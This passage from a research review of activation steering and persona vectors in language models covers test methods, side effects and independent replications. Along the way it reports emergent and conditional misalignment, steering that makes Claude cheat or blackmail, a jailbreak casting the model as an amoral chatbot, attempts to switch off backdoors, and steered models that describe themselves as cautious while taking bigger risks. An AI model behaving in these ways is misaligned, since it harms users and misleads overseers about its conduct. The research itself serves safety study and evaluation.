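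A trait can also remain hidden until a particular prompt brings it out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found this in models trained on a mix of bad and good data, models given further training on good examples, and models trained with inoculation prompting. The quick repairs in OpenAI's experiments may therefore have been less complete than they seemed. Riché and colleagues found that inoculated models could misbehave even when a prompt negated the original request, as in "You do not give dangerous extreme sports advice". They found no such triggers with the basic inoculation adapter in three setups. Tests should include both the system prompt used in training and new ones, because in Grant and colleagues' experiments most of the remaining evil behavior disappeared when the prompt changed.

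Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Don't Inoculate Everything* by setting aside the 5% of examples that showed only the wanted trait. They repeated these examples to make up 25% of training, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and used the inoculation prompt for the rest. The unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts in all six setups, and the models kept more of the wanted trait. The method depends on careful sorting, because mistaking examples of the unwanted trait for clean ones made that trait much more common.

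## Testing whether steering worked and what it damaged

Researchers usually measure the effect of steering by having an LLM judge rate how strongly the answers show a trait. They can't conclude much from a higher rating alone. A short prompt might have raised it just as much, the vector may also have changed many other traits, and the judge may have rated garbled text highly. Results are also hard to compare because, as *SteeringControl* (2025) notes, studies differ in their datasets, how they extract directions and how they define the behaviours.

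### A test plan

A reasonably complete test of a trait vector looks like this:

1. Split the prompts into three sets. Build the vector with one, choose the layer and strength with another, and keep the last for the final result.
2. Steer at several strengths, both toward the trait and away from it, and go far enough that the text starts to break down.
3. Collect answers to the same prompts from the unsteered model, from the model with a written instruction, and from the model steered along several random directions of the same length.
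4. Score every answer separately for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.
5. Run capability tests on the steered model, including some that require written answers.
6. Have people score a sample of the answers without knowing which method produced them, and compare their scores with the judge's.

If steering is not tested on prompts that weren't used to choose its settings, a lucky choice can look like success. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) first tested their vectors on four moral dilemmas, where three settings raised the intended score by 0.09 or 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. On eight new dilemmas, the same settings lowered it by 0.02 to 0.07.

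Gao (2026) points out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* that the same vector can work on one sample and fail on the next. A mean gain of 20 points could therefore come from 20 points on every prompt, or from 100 points on one prompt in five and none on the rest, so it helps to report the share of prompts on which the vector worked.

Steering with random directions shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 post, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) in 16 models. A direction based on a published probe worked no better than random ones.

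One random direction isn't a sufficient control for a steering experiment. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) steered three open-weight models along a direction for disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". A random direction of the same length had little effect on Llama and Gemma. In Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the share of answers containing a disclaimer by 25 percentage points, compared with 10 points from subtracting the real direction. Maczan has no confirmed explanation, and one random direction can't show whether Qwen is unusually sensitive or the result was a fluke. Kocielnik and colleagues used eight random directions per model and counted a steering effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random directions.

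For capability tests, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends small versions of popular benchmarks together with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token *i*. If it gives every token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. If steering halves those probabilities, the perplexity rises to 16. Some increase may be harmless, since a model that now talks like a pirate ought to be worse at predicting ordinary prose. A prompt that produces the same pirate gives a fairer comparison than the unsteered model does.

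Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to written answers. Izawa and colleagues' MMLU results are consistent with this. Lu and colleagues tested capping on benchmarks that included maths and instruction following, which were more likely to detect such damage.

### Checking the judge

Some traits are easy to judge. Maczan labelled 87 answers by hand and agreed with the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, on every disclaimer, but disclaimers use standard phrases that are easy to recognize.

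Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) had the harder task of scoring 67 behaviours in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. Scores from their two judge models, which came from different companies, had a rank correlation of 0.93. But when people rated answers blind, their ratings reproduced the main judge's ordering on only 4 of 15 prominent behaviours. Noise in the human ratings may explain part of this, but agreement between two language models is clearly no substitute for agreement with people. In Ding and colleagues' work, even the models agreed less well on exact scores than on rankings.

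In *PersonaManifold* (2026), six psychology students compared responses from different personas without seeing the persona descriptions. This design is useful because it kept the students from seeing a trait in the text just because they expected it. Three of them then rated 100 steered dialogues for whether the behaviour felt like that of "a coherent, real person". The researchers chose the three who had agreed with one another most, which probably makes the ratings look more consistent than those of a typical group.

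That question about a real person is worth copying. A judge that scores only the trait may rate a caricature higher, because the trait is easier to detect there.

### Comparing methods at equal coherence

A stronger push tends to raise the trait score at first and to lower coherence, so the winner of a comparison can depend on how hard each method pushes. These invented results are for enthusiasm, with both scores out of 100:

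| Method | Strength | Trait score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | none | 12 | 95 |
| Prompt | none | 71 | 92 |
| Vector A | 1 | 40 | 90 |
| Vector A | 2 | 56 | 80 |
| Vector A | 3 | 84 | 31 |
| Vector B | 1 | 30 | 94 |
| Vector B | 2 | 60 | 85 |
| Vector B | 3 | 68 | 70 |

Vector A at strength 3 has the highest trait score, but most of its answers resemble "Wow! Amazing! Amazing wow!" The judge correctly scores these answers as enthusiastic, even though they are unusable.

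Comparing the vectors at the same strength doesn't show which is better either, because A is ahead at strengths 1 and 3 and B is ahead at 2. A strength of 2 also means different things in different models, because their activations differ in length. Maczan reports typical lengths of roughly 2 for Llama, 12 for Qwen and 50 for Gemma.

It is fairer to compare trait scores at the same level of coherence, say 85. At that level, B scores 60. A's trait score rises from 40 to 56 as its coherence falls from 90 to 80, so at 85 it would be about 48. B is therefore the better vector, although the prompt beats both. Heyman and Vandeputte made their comparison this way, and Izawa and colleagues set a minimum coherence of 80.

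Averaging only the coherent answers can hide the damage steering did. If 90 out of 100 answers are gibberish and the other 10 are excellent, the average will still be excellent.

Maczan's results contain a real case. The table pools the three steered models, which gave disclaimers in 54% of answers without steering.

| Strength | Disclaimers, direction added | Disclaimers, direction subtracted | Broken answers |
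|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 77% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 65% | 5% | 15% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Maczan chose strength 2, which kept broken answers below 1%. Strength 6 would look best if only disclaimers were counted, but adding the direction at that strength also removes them, because none of the output is usable text.

### Fifty behaviours in one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (which also appeared as *What Can We Actually Steer?*), found a similar rise and fall across a much wider range of 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. These included personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, stock characters such as pirates, formatting habits, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They built each vector from 200 examples, added it at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 rate the trait, coherence and relevance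 in separate calls.

As steering strength increased, trait expression rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths, and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and came close to zero at the highest strengths. The decline in trait expression is unsurprising, since incoherent text can't express much of a personality. A few behaviours, mostly formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering. Vectors built from more examples could also be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed, so each new vector needs its own sweep of strengths.

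Bas and Novak then compared steering with a one-line prompt telling the same model whom to be:

| Type of behaviour | Trait score, steering | Trait score, prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. For example, a vector may change the style of an answer without adding facts about Marie Curie's life. This is plausible, but they steered at only one layer, and other layers might work better for public figures.

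The top half of the table makes steering look better than it was, because the comparison was not at equal coherence. Averaged over all behaviours, steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted answers, and 44.0 for relevance, against 78.6 or 82.4 depending on the model. The averages for personality traits alone may be better. Still, scoring three points higher than prompting on a trait is not much of an improvement if the answers often stray from the question.

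Steering beat prompting by more than 60 points on hallucination, one of the largest gains. Bas and Novak take this as a sign that attackers could easily steer models into such failures. It could also mean that the prompt was a weak baseline, since a model trained to be accurate may resist an instruction to make things up. Or the vector may have disrupted the model enough to cause false statements. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help test this.

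### Vectors for rival ethical theories

A vector can beat random directions and still represent something other than its label. Xu and Sun studied vectors for Kantian deontology, in which an act is right or wrong because of the rule behind it, and act utilitarianism, in which it is right or wrong because of how much welfare results. The usual way to build a Kantian vector is to contrast an instruction to reason like a Kantian with a neutral request for a decision. These prompts differ both in the choice of Kant and in whether they ask the model to apply an ethical theory at all, and the vector may mostly represent the second difference.

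Their competing-target test compares the vector with one built in the same way for the rival theory. A judge scores every answer for both. If $K(\mathbf{v})$ and $U(\mathbf{v})$ are the Kantian and utilitarian scores under a vector **v**, the specificity of the pair is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[K(\mathbf{v}_K)-K(\mathbf{v}_U)\;+\;U(\mathbf{v}_U)-U(\mathbf{v}_K)\big].$$

Suppose the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score from 0.40 to 0.52, and the utilitarian vector raises the same score to 0.50. Then only 0.02 of the Kantian vector's 0.12 gain is specific to it.

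Xu and Sun ran the test on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They decided in advance that a specificity below 1/12 (about 0.083) would be too small to be useful. They then used a statistical test that can show a difference is below that margin, rather than just fail to find one. Written instructions separated the theories by 0.74 to 0.98. The vectors' specificity was below the margin in all six configurations in every model. At the higher strength, the two vectors gave word-for-word identical answers in 5% to 31% of cases, though in Qwen most of these matched the unsteered answer.

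The geometry suggests why. Any two vectors split into a part they share and a part that distinguishes them:

$$\mathbf{v}_K = \mathbf{s}+\mathbf{d}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_U = \mathbf{s}-\mathbf{d}.$$

If the vectors are (4, 1) and (4, −1), then **s** is (4, 0) and **d** is (0, 1). Here **d** accounts for 1/17 of each vector's squared length, or about 6%. In the real models, it accounted for 5% to 8%. The shared part, **s**, was close to the direction for a generic instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework.

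A weakness of the main experiment is that its steering was gentle. The largest push was between a sixth and a half of the difference that the written instruction makes to the activations. It barely changed either score, and any two vectors that do almost nothing will look interchangeable. A follow-up with larger pushes is more informative. At twice the size of the instruction's effect, the vectors separated the theories by at most about a sixth as much as prompting did. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which share much less of their direction, achieved a quarter to four tenths of prompting's separation, so a vector can pass this test. Steering along **d** alone, with a larger push, did about as well for the ethical theories before the quality of the answers suffered.

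No humans scored the answers. The two judge models' scores for how Kantian an answer was correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.34), but the models gave the same verdict on every vector they both scored.

Role vectors should be tested this way too, because prompts to act as a lawyer or a doctor both tell the model to play somebody. Kelkar and colleagues subtracted the default assistant from their skeptic and judge vectors, so both vectors partly point away from the assistant. That shared direction might explain part of their similar effects on sycophancy.

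### Side effects on other behaviours

Ong and colleagues looked for side effects across all 67 of their behaviours, which ranged from concision to detecting harmful intent, rather than checking a single rival target. They built a direction for each behaviour in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the 47 to 52 directions per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. For each of these, they found the range of strengths that left the text intact and generated answers at five strengths within it. The 96 prompts included coding problems, messages from upset customers and borderline-harmful requests, which were needed to detect changes in refusals.

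The judge scored each answer on every behaviour from 1 to 4. The side effect on a behaviour is the slope of its score against steering strength, multiplied by the width of the usable range of strengths. For example, if steering toward concision lowers the expertise score by 1.5 points per unit of strength and the usable range is 0.4 wide, the side effect on expertise is −0.6 points.

Steering one behaviour had a statistically significant side effect on roughly 22 to 33 others, or 33% to 50% of the pairs. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas steering along random directions changed scores by about 0.007. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering toward harmful-intent detection affected 9. Steering tended to make answers either more elaborate or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Length alone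 explained at most 19% of the side effects.

Steering toward one behaviour sometimes increased a second, while steering toward the second reduced the first. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like these.

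Cosine similarity between two steering vectors is an unreliable check for side effects. The similarity of A to B is the same as that of B to A, so it can't predict that steering with A will increase B's trait while steering with B decreases A's. The best similarity measure explained no more than 23% of the variation in side effects, and a low similarity to the refusal direction was no evidence that a vector would leave refusals unchanged.

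Ong and colleagues' forecast takes account of what later layers do to the vector. From ordinary unsteered answers, they fit a matrix *W* that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer, and a probe $\mathbf{r}_j$ that predicts the judge's score for behaviour *j* at the later layer. The forecast for steering along $\mathbf{v}_i$ is then

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W\mathbf{v}_i)\cdot\mathbf{r}_j.$$

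Suppose **v** is (1, 0) and the probe for refusal is (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0, which suggests no side effect on refusal. If *W* turns **v** into (0.6, −0.8), the dot product with the probe gives a forecast of −0.8, so the model should refuse less.

The method got the sign right for 68% to 78% of the side effects it predicted to be in the largest tenth. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right for 50% to 58% of them. The method was less good at predicting size. Some behaviours change easily whatever one steers, and ranking side effects by how easily each behaviour changes was more accurate than using the method's predictions. The evaluation also left out behaviours that the probes couldn't recognise reliably. A developer could use the forecasts to decide which behaviours to test first, but would still need to run the tests, because the sign was wrong for about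 a quarter of the side effects predicted to be largest.

### Why questionnaires are not enough

A questionnaire is an easy way to measure a persona. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) measured the effect of a vector by having the steered model fill in a personality questionnaire. But a questionnaire only measures how the model describes itself. Kocielnik and colleagues' trait-description vectors changed the model's questionnaire answers but never its gambling.

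Kocielnik and colleagues varied the strength of those vectors from 0.5 to 8 to check whether they were too weak to affect behaviour. The effect on gambling stayed within the range of random directions. A test of behaviour can also be too narrow. Vectors built from the model's own choices in one gambling task kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so even a large change in one game is weak evidence about risk-taking in general.

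They also combined a vector **b** that changes gambling with a vector **q** that changes questionnaire answers:

$$\mathbf{v} = (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{b} \pm \beta\,\mathbf{q},$$

rescaled to a standard length, with β between 0.3 and 0.7. With the plus sign, what the model reported and what it did moved in the same direction 91% of the time. With the minus sign, they moved in opposite directions 77% of the time on average, and 69% to 89% depending on the model. A steered model can therefore describe itself as more cautious while it takes bigger risks, and a questionnaire would record the change as an improvement.

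An attacker would need access to the activations to create this mismatch on purpose. A developer might also create it by accident by tuning a vector on questionnaire scores alone. The experiments measured single decisions in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how the mismatch would affect behavior over a long task.

Self-descriptions also depend on the format of the prompt. Maczan asked eight instruction-tuned models questions such as "What does it feel like to be you?", using the same weights with and without the chat template, the formatting that marks which lines belong to the user and which to the assistant. Removing the template lowered the share of answers containing a disclaimer from 53% to 36% and raised the share claiming some kind of experience, such as "I feel", from 1% to 15%. The pattern held in all eight models.

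Adding the disclaimer direction could replace the template's effect:

| Model | No template | No template, direction added | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28% | 50% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 75% | 75% |

The matching rates are good evidence that the direction can reproduce the template's effect on disclaimers, but they don't show that the template works through that direction. Tests of a persona vector need to use the same template in every condition. Otherwise, a change in formatting could account for a 17-point difference in how often a model calls itself just an AI.

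A test should also count disclaimers and claims of experience separately. When Maczan subtracted the disclaimer direction, claims of experience mostly stayed the same. The directions for disclaimers and for claims of experience had a positive cosine similarity, between 0.17 and 0.44, so they are not opposite ends of a scale.

### One vector, four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, raises a more basic doubt about naming directions. He used gradient descent to learn a single vector that steers for a different task at each of four strengths. At one strength, for example, it makes the model write with negative sentiment. He also learned two vectors that steer for different tasks, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

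Much of the work on persona vectors assumes that moving further along a direction gives more of the same effect, and that adding two directions gives both of their effects. These results contradict both assumptions. If neither holds in general, a name such as "sycophancy" describes a vector only at the strengths where someone has tested it. A vector that produces flattery at strength 2 might produce something else at strength 4, and a developer who combines two trait vectors that work separately needs to test the combination too. When projections are used for monitoring, a very high projection may not mean a very large amount of the trait.

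There are other reasons to doubt that a steering vector represents the concept it is named after. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that perpendicular changes to a steering vector can leave its effect almost the same, so many different vectors can account for the same behaviour. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, used sparse autoencoders to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B. If a vector represents its named concept, the autoencoder latent for that concept should be prominent. The matching latent was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was no better than chance. Some of these failures may be due to the autoencoders, whose dictionaries and labels are imperfect.

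Critics could object that Hewitt went looking for strange vectors. Gradient descent can find a vector that does almost anything, whereas a difference of means is at least based on how the model behaves when it shows the trait. Hewitt anticipates this objection, but he sees no reason to call an average of activations more natural than a learned vector, and points out that learned vectors often steer better. He invites critics to define naturalness precisely enough to rule out his examples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

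Hewitt's experiments prove that such vectors exist, but they don't show how often an ordinary trait vector behaves this way. Ong and colleagues found that judge scores changed almost linearly with steering strength within the usable ranges, which suggests that difference-of-means vectors are fairly predictable there. Hewitt says that additive steering and linear probes work well, and that some directions may be truly linear. He objects to relying on linearity without strong tests of each intervention.

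## What independent tests of developers' claims have found

Several of the best-known results on personas come from the companies that build the models or from researchers those companies support. OpenAI found the "toxic persona" latent in its GPT-4o model, and Anthropic supported the work on the Assistant Axis. Outside researchers have since tested some of these claims, but how much they could test depended mainly on whether they could download the model.

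Anyone with enough computing power can test a claim about an open-weight model by direct replication, repeating the measurement on the same weights, and the result can show that the claim is wrong. For a closed model, outsiders can only attempt a conceptual replication, looking for the same effect elsewhere. Some work falls in between. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Claude with natural language autoencoders, but they also released training code and trained autoencoders for open models, so outsiders can test the method but can't repeat the audits of Claude.

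| Claim | Models in the original study | What outsiders can test |
|---|---|---|
| The Assistant Axis separates the default assistant from other roles | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | The claim itself |
| Natural language autoencoders reveal things a model has not written | Claude models | The method, in open models |
| A toxic persona latent contributes to emergent misalignment | GPT-4o | Whether open models have such latents, as the Bonn team did |
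| Emotion vectors influence behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Whether open models have such vectors |
| A model can notice a concept injected into its activations | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Whether open models can do the same |

### Rebuilding the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (November 2026) comes closest to directly replicating the Assistant Axis. Daniel Yoo of Carnegie Mellon University, Naama Rozen of Tel Aviv University and independent researcher Evan Harris rebuilt the axis in Qwen 3 32B from 30 of Lu and colleagues' 275 roles and 50 of their 240 questions. None of the three lists an affiliation with Anthropic.

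The similarity of 0.964 between their English axis and the published one is nearly as high as the 0.969 between two runs of their own. Most of the small mismatch is therefore probably noise from the model's random sampling of answers. A standard correction estimates how similar two directions would be without such noise:

$$\text{corrected similarity} \approx \frac{\text{measured similarity}}{\sqrt{a\,b}},$$

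where *a* and *b* measure how well repeated extractions of each direction agree with one another. For the rebuilt axis, *a* is 0.969. For the published axis, *b* can't be more than 1, so the corrected similarity is at least 0.979.

This is strong evidence that Lu and colleagues' procedure gives a stable direction in Qwen. It is weaker evidence that the direction is the right one, because Yoo and colleagues reused the procedure, the judge model and a subset of the roles. They also used Chen and colleagues' method to contrast the assistant with five other roles, and the resulting direction had a similarity of 0.831 with the published axis. But they had picked those roles from the far end of that axis, which makes a match more likely.

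They also repeated the steering experiment using a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot invented by Machiavelli, followed by 315 harmful requests in each of nine non-English languages. Without steering, the model gave useful help with 51.1% of the requests. Steering toward the assistant cut this to 22.9%, and steering away from it raised it to 57.7%. The attack, the languages and the judge all differed from those in the original experiment, so Lu and colleagues' finding that the axis affects harmful role-play seems fairly robust, at least in Qwen.

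Yoo and colleagues did not rebuild the original work's map of 275 roles, look for drift over long conversations, or check whether activation capping reduces harmful answers by nearly 60% while preserving the model's abilities.

### The axis in thirty other languages

In the rest of the study, Yoo and colleagues extended the work to 30 languages, using GPT-5.6 Sol to translate the prompts and building an axis in each language. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. It averaged 0.846 for languages with a lot of text on the web, 0.777 for those with a moderate amount and 0.577 for those with little.

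Noise explains little of the gap for Swahili. The axes from two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, so the correction above raises the similarity to English only from 0.378 to about 0.41. Chinese is an exception to the trend, because it has plenty of text but its axis had a similarity of only 0.621 with the English one. The Chinese axis was also the longest of the 31, meaning the default assistant and the other roles were furthest apart in Chinese. Yoo and colleagues speculate that the Chinese assistant may have an extra element of rule-following, since Qwen models avoid politically sensitive topics in Chinese.

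No native speakers checked the translations, and poor ones could also produce differences between languages. Role-play worked less well in languages with little text, where the judge rated 38% of answers as fully in role, compared with 82% in languages with a lot. The trends held when the researchers used all the answers regardless of rating. In Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, similarity to English also rose with the amount of text in a language, though less consistently in Llama.

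Yoo and colleagues tested whether activation-capping thresholds set in English suit other languages. They projected each language's average default activation onto the English axis and compared it with the English minimum. Only the English average was above that minimum, so a cap with these thresholds would raise the average activation of the ordinary assistant in all 30 other languages, and by more in those with less text.

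The count of 30 is less alarming than it sounds because Lu and colleagues set the minimum close to the English assistant's average, so even a small shift puts a language below it. The size of the shortfall matters more, but the comparison didn't involve running a capped model, so the study doesn't show how the shortfall affects answers. An English cap might make Swahili answers safer or worse.

The English axis still appears useful for steering in other languages. Steering away from the assistant produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often with a language's own axis than with the English one. The own-language axis was slightly better for steering toward the assistant, but the difference was statistically significant only at the weakest setting. The gap between the axes is much smaller than the cosine similarities might suggest. For capping, recalibrating the threshold for each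 language may matter more than rebuilding the axis.

### Looking for Claude's emotion vectors elsewhere

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a vector for each of 171 emotions. They had the model write 205,200 short stories depicting the emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed directions that also varied in neutral dialogues. The first two principal components of the resulting vectors corresponded to valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Steering with the vectors changed which activities Claude preferred and could make it cheat or blackmail more often.

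Anthropic published its list of emotions and its main prompts, but not its code or the stories. Outsiders therefore had to reconstruct parts of the method as well as use a different model.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed the original most closely. Hollowell, working alone at the University of North Carolina, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 stories and ran them through the base version of Gemma 2 27B. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), from ETH Zurich, used only nine stories per emotion but tested two post-trained models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each on stories written by both. The table shows correlations with human ratings of the same emotions.

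| Study | Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B, base | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.72–0.76 | 0.17–0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79–0.83 | 0.21–0.41 |

Valence appeared in every model, but arousal was less reliable. Hollowell matched Anthropic's figure for arousal but did not count this as a replication, because the correlation appeared only with all 171 emotions and only in late layers. Van der Ben and colleagues found that arousal depended on which model wrote the stories. Neither model they tested got above 0.21 with Apertus's stories, while both exceeded 0.4 with Gemma's.

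The choice of layer also affects the result. Anthropic and Hollowell used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, but van der Ben and colleagues report the best correlation from any layer. In Gemma-4-E4B with Apertus's stories, the correlation for valence peaked before the middle of the network, fell to nearly zero a few layers later and recovered only slightly, so someone who tested only at Anthropic's depth would probably have reported a failure.

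Recovering valence is also a fairly easy test. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 using only the fixed vectors that the model assigns to individual tokens, before any layer had processed the text. Part of the pattern must therefore come from the words that tend to appear in happy and sad stories. His base model had no assistant training, so the result supports the view that post-training inherits representations of emotion, but it doesn't show how an assistant uses them. Neither study tested steering.

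### Steering with emotions in Llama

Junyuan Hong, an incoming assistant professor, tested steering as part of an independent reproduction in Llama 3.1 8B, which he describes in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*. He used the full 205,200 stories and wrote the code with Anthropic's Claude Code. He says the model met nine of his eleven criteria, although his table marks ten as passed.

The vectors detected emotions well. Hong gave the model twelve short scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, such as the death of a dog, and in nine of them the vector for the implied emotion was the best match. The vector for "afraid" also became more active as the user reported taking larger doses of a painkiller. To measure preferences, he had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. For 139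 of the 171 emotions, an activity's rating correlated with how strongly it activated the emotion's vector, with a coefficient of at least 0.3 in either direction.

The steering results were very different from Claude's:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between an emotion's link to preference and its effect under steering | 0.85 | −0.96 |
| Change in rating, positive emotion | +212 (blissful) | −4.6 (content) |
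| Change in rating, "hostile" | −303 | +0.7 |

Adding an emotion associated with liked activities raised Claude's preference for the steered activities but very slightly lowered Llama's. Hong's criterion for causal influence ignored the sign of the correlation, so a value of −0.96 passed, and he describes this as stronger than the original result. But the claim that positive emotions increase preference did not replicate, since only 3 of 35 emotions shifted the ratings in the expected direction.

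Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, which he says makes the model reject unsafe activities more strongly when it is steered toward a positive emotion. But in an earlier, smaller run, he found effects in the expected direction for all ten emotions tested. Llama's safety training can't have changed between runs, so something in the method probably contributed to the reversal.

Hong also attributes the small effects to Llama's ratings spanning a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. Even divided by 3.6, Claude's effects would be about +59 and −84, far larger than those he observed. A comparison with random vectors would help show whether such small shifts are meaningful. He chose this model for the full run because it had done best in his first round of tests, so its successes may overstate how well the finding generalises.

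### Can a model notice an injected concept?

Anthropic's introspection experiments used steering to test whether a model can notice changes to its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey told Claude that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations. He then added the vector for a concept, such as text in all capitals, and asked whether Claude noticed anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and they almost never reported one when he had injected nothing. If models could do this reliably, developers could ask a model about changes to its own persona as well as measure them from outside.

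The broadest outside test is *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), which came out on 4 December 2026. Shiller ran the existing experiments on a wide range of models for Eleos AI, which is separate from Anthropic, and published the code. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection.

Shiller examines the assistant persona as one factor. Many assistants have learned to say that, as an AI, they have no thoughts or feelings. Such a model may answer "no" whatever its activations contain, so a low detection rate could come from how it has learned to describe itself. Training that made the persona more willing to discuss inner states could then look like better introspection.

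Steering may also just make a model less sure of its answers. Sridharan, in *Introspection or entropy?*, tested this in 14 open-weight models with 50 concepts. He measured how strongly a model leaned toward "yes":

$$\ell = \log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}.$$

He compared how much an injection changed ℓ for the detection question with how much it changed ℓ for unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether the Earth is flat.

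Suppose ℓ starts at −3 for the detection question and −10 for the flat-Earth question, and the injection halves both. ℓ then rises more for the flat-Earth question, by 5 instead of 1.5. But the probability of "yes" to that question rises only from 0.005% to 0.7%, while for the detection question it rises from about 5% to 18%. Because the model still almost always says no to the flat-Earth question, Lindsey's own control, which counted "yes" answers to unrelated questions, would suggest that the injection affected only the detection question.

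On average, Sridharan found almost no difference between the two kinds of question (0.013, 95% confidence interval −0.138 to 0.163), but the difference varied widely between models, from +4.14 in a small Qwen model to −2.83 in a larger one. The example illustrates a weakness of this measure. Questions with a more extreme starting point tend to move further, so a model could detect the injection and still score below zero.

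Two other tests deal with that problem better. In the first, Sridharan reversed the questions so that the correct answer was "yes", such as whether the Earth is round. A general push toward "yes" would have strengthened the correct answer, but strong preferences for either answer tended to weaken. In the second, he injected either a named concept or a very different one, then asked the models whether they detected the named concept. None of the 14 models leaned toward "yes" significantly more when the concept matched. They seemed to react to the injection without identifying the concept.

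### The case for some introspection in open models

The strongest reply to Sridharan is that he kept steering while the models answered, so the vector could directly make the concept's name more likely. *Latent Introspection* (2026), from ACS Research and Charles University, avoided this by steering only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation and switching the vector off before asking about it. The model's first reply was also fixed in advance, so the model could not work out the answer from its own odd wording, as *Latent introspection and other open source introspection* explains.

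They still found a signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, mostly in the probabilities of possible answers and not in the text it wrote. One of the researchers thinks the best evidence is that the model could identify the concept without active steering, because a bias toward "yes" can't explain this. Two larger models also showed signals, but the effect of the prompt varied. A document about introspection helped Qwen 32B but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

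Even a real signal may not amount to introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a test of introspection must rule out clues in the input and require the model to represent its own state, not just respond to it. They found that models could not reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to the text they were reading. This suggests that the models notice something unusual without recognizing that it came from inside them. *Latent Introspection* leaves open whether its signal would pass such a test.

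*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports an independent researcher's test of the original design on a much larger model. The researcher injected "love" and "all caps" at five strengths and with two prompts. None of the 400 trials met Lindsey's criteria, and there were no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. The model wrote sensibly at low strengths but didn't mention the concept, and by the time it named the concept, at high strengths, it was writing nonsense.

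Each combination of concept, strength and prompt had 20 trials. If one combination had worked 20% of the time, as in Claude Opus, the chance of it failing in all 20 trials would have been about 1%. But the researcher tested only two concepts, and the 20% for Opus is an average over many. To save money, the researcher had to run a compressed version of the model, and the compression may have disturbed its activations. They also used different injection software from Anthropic's.

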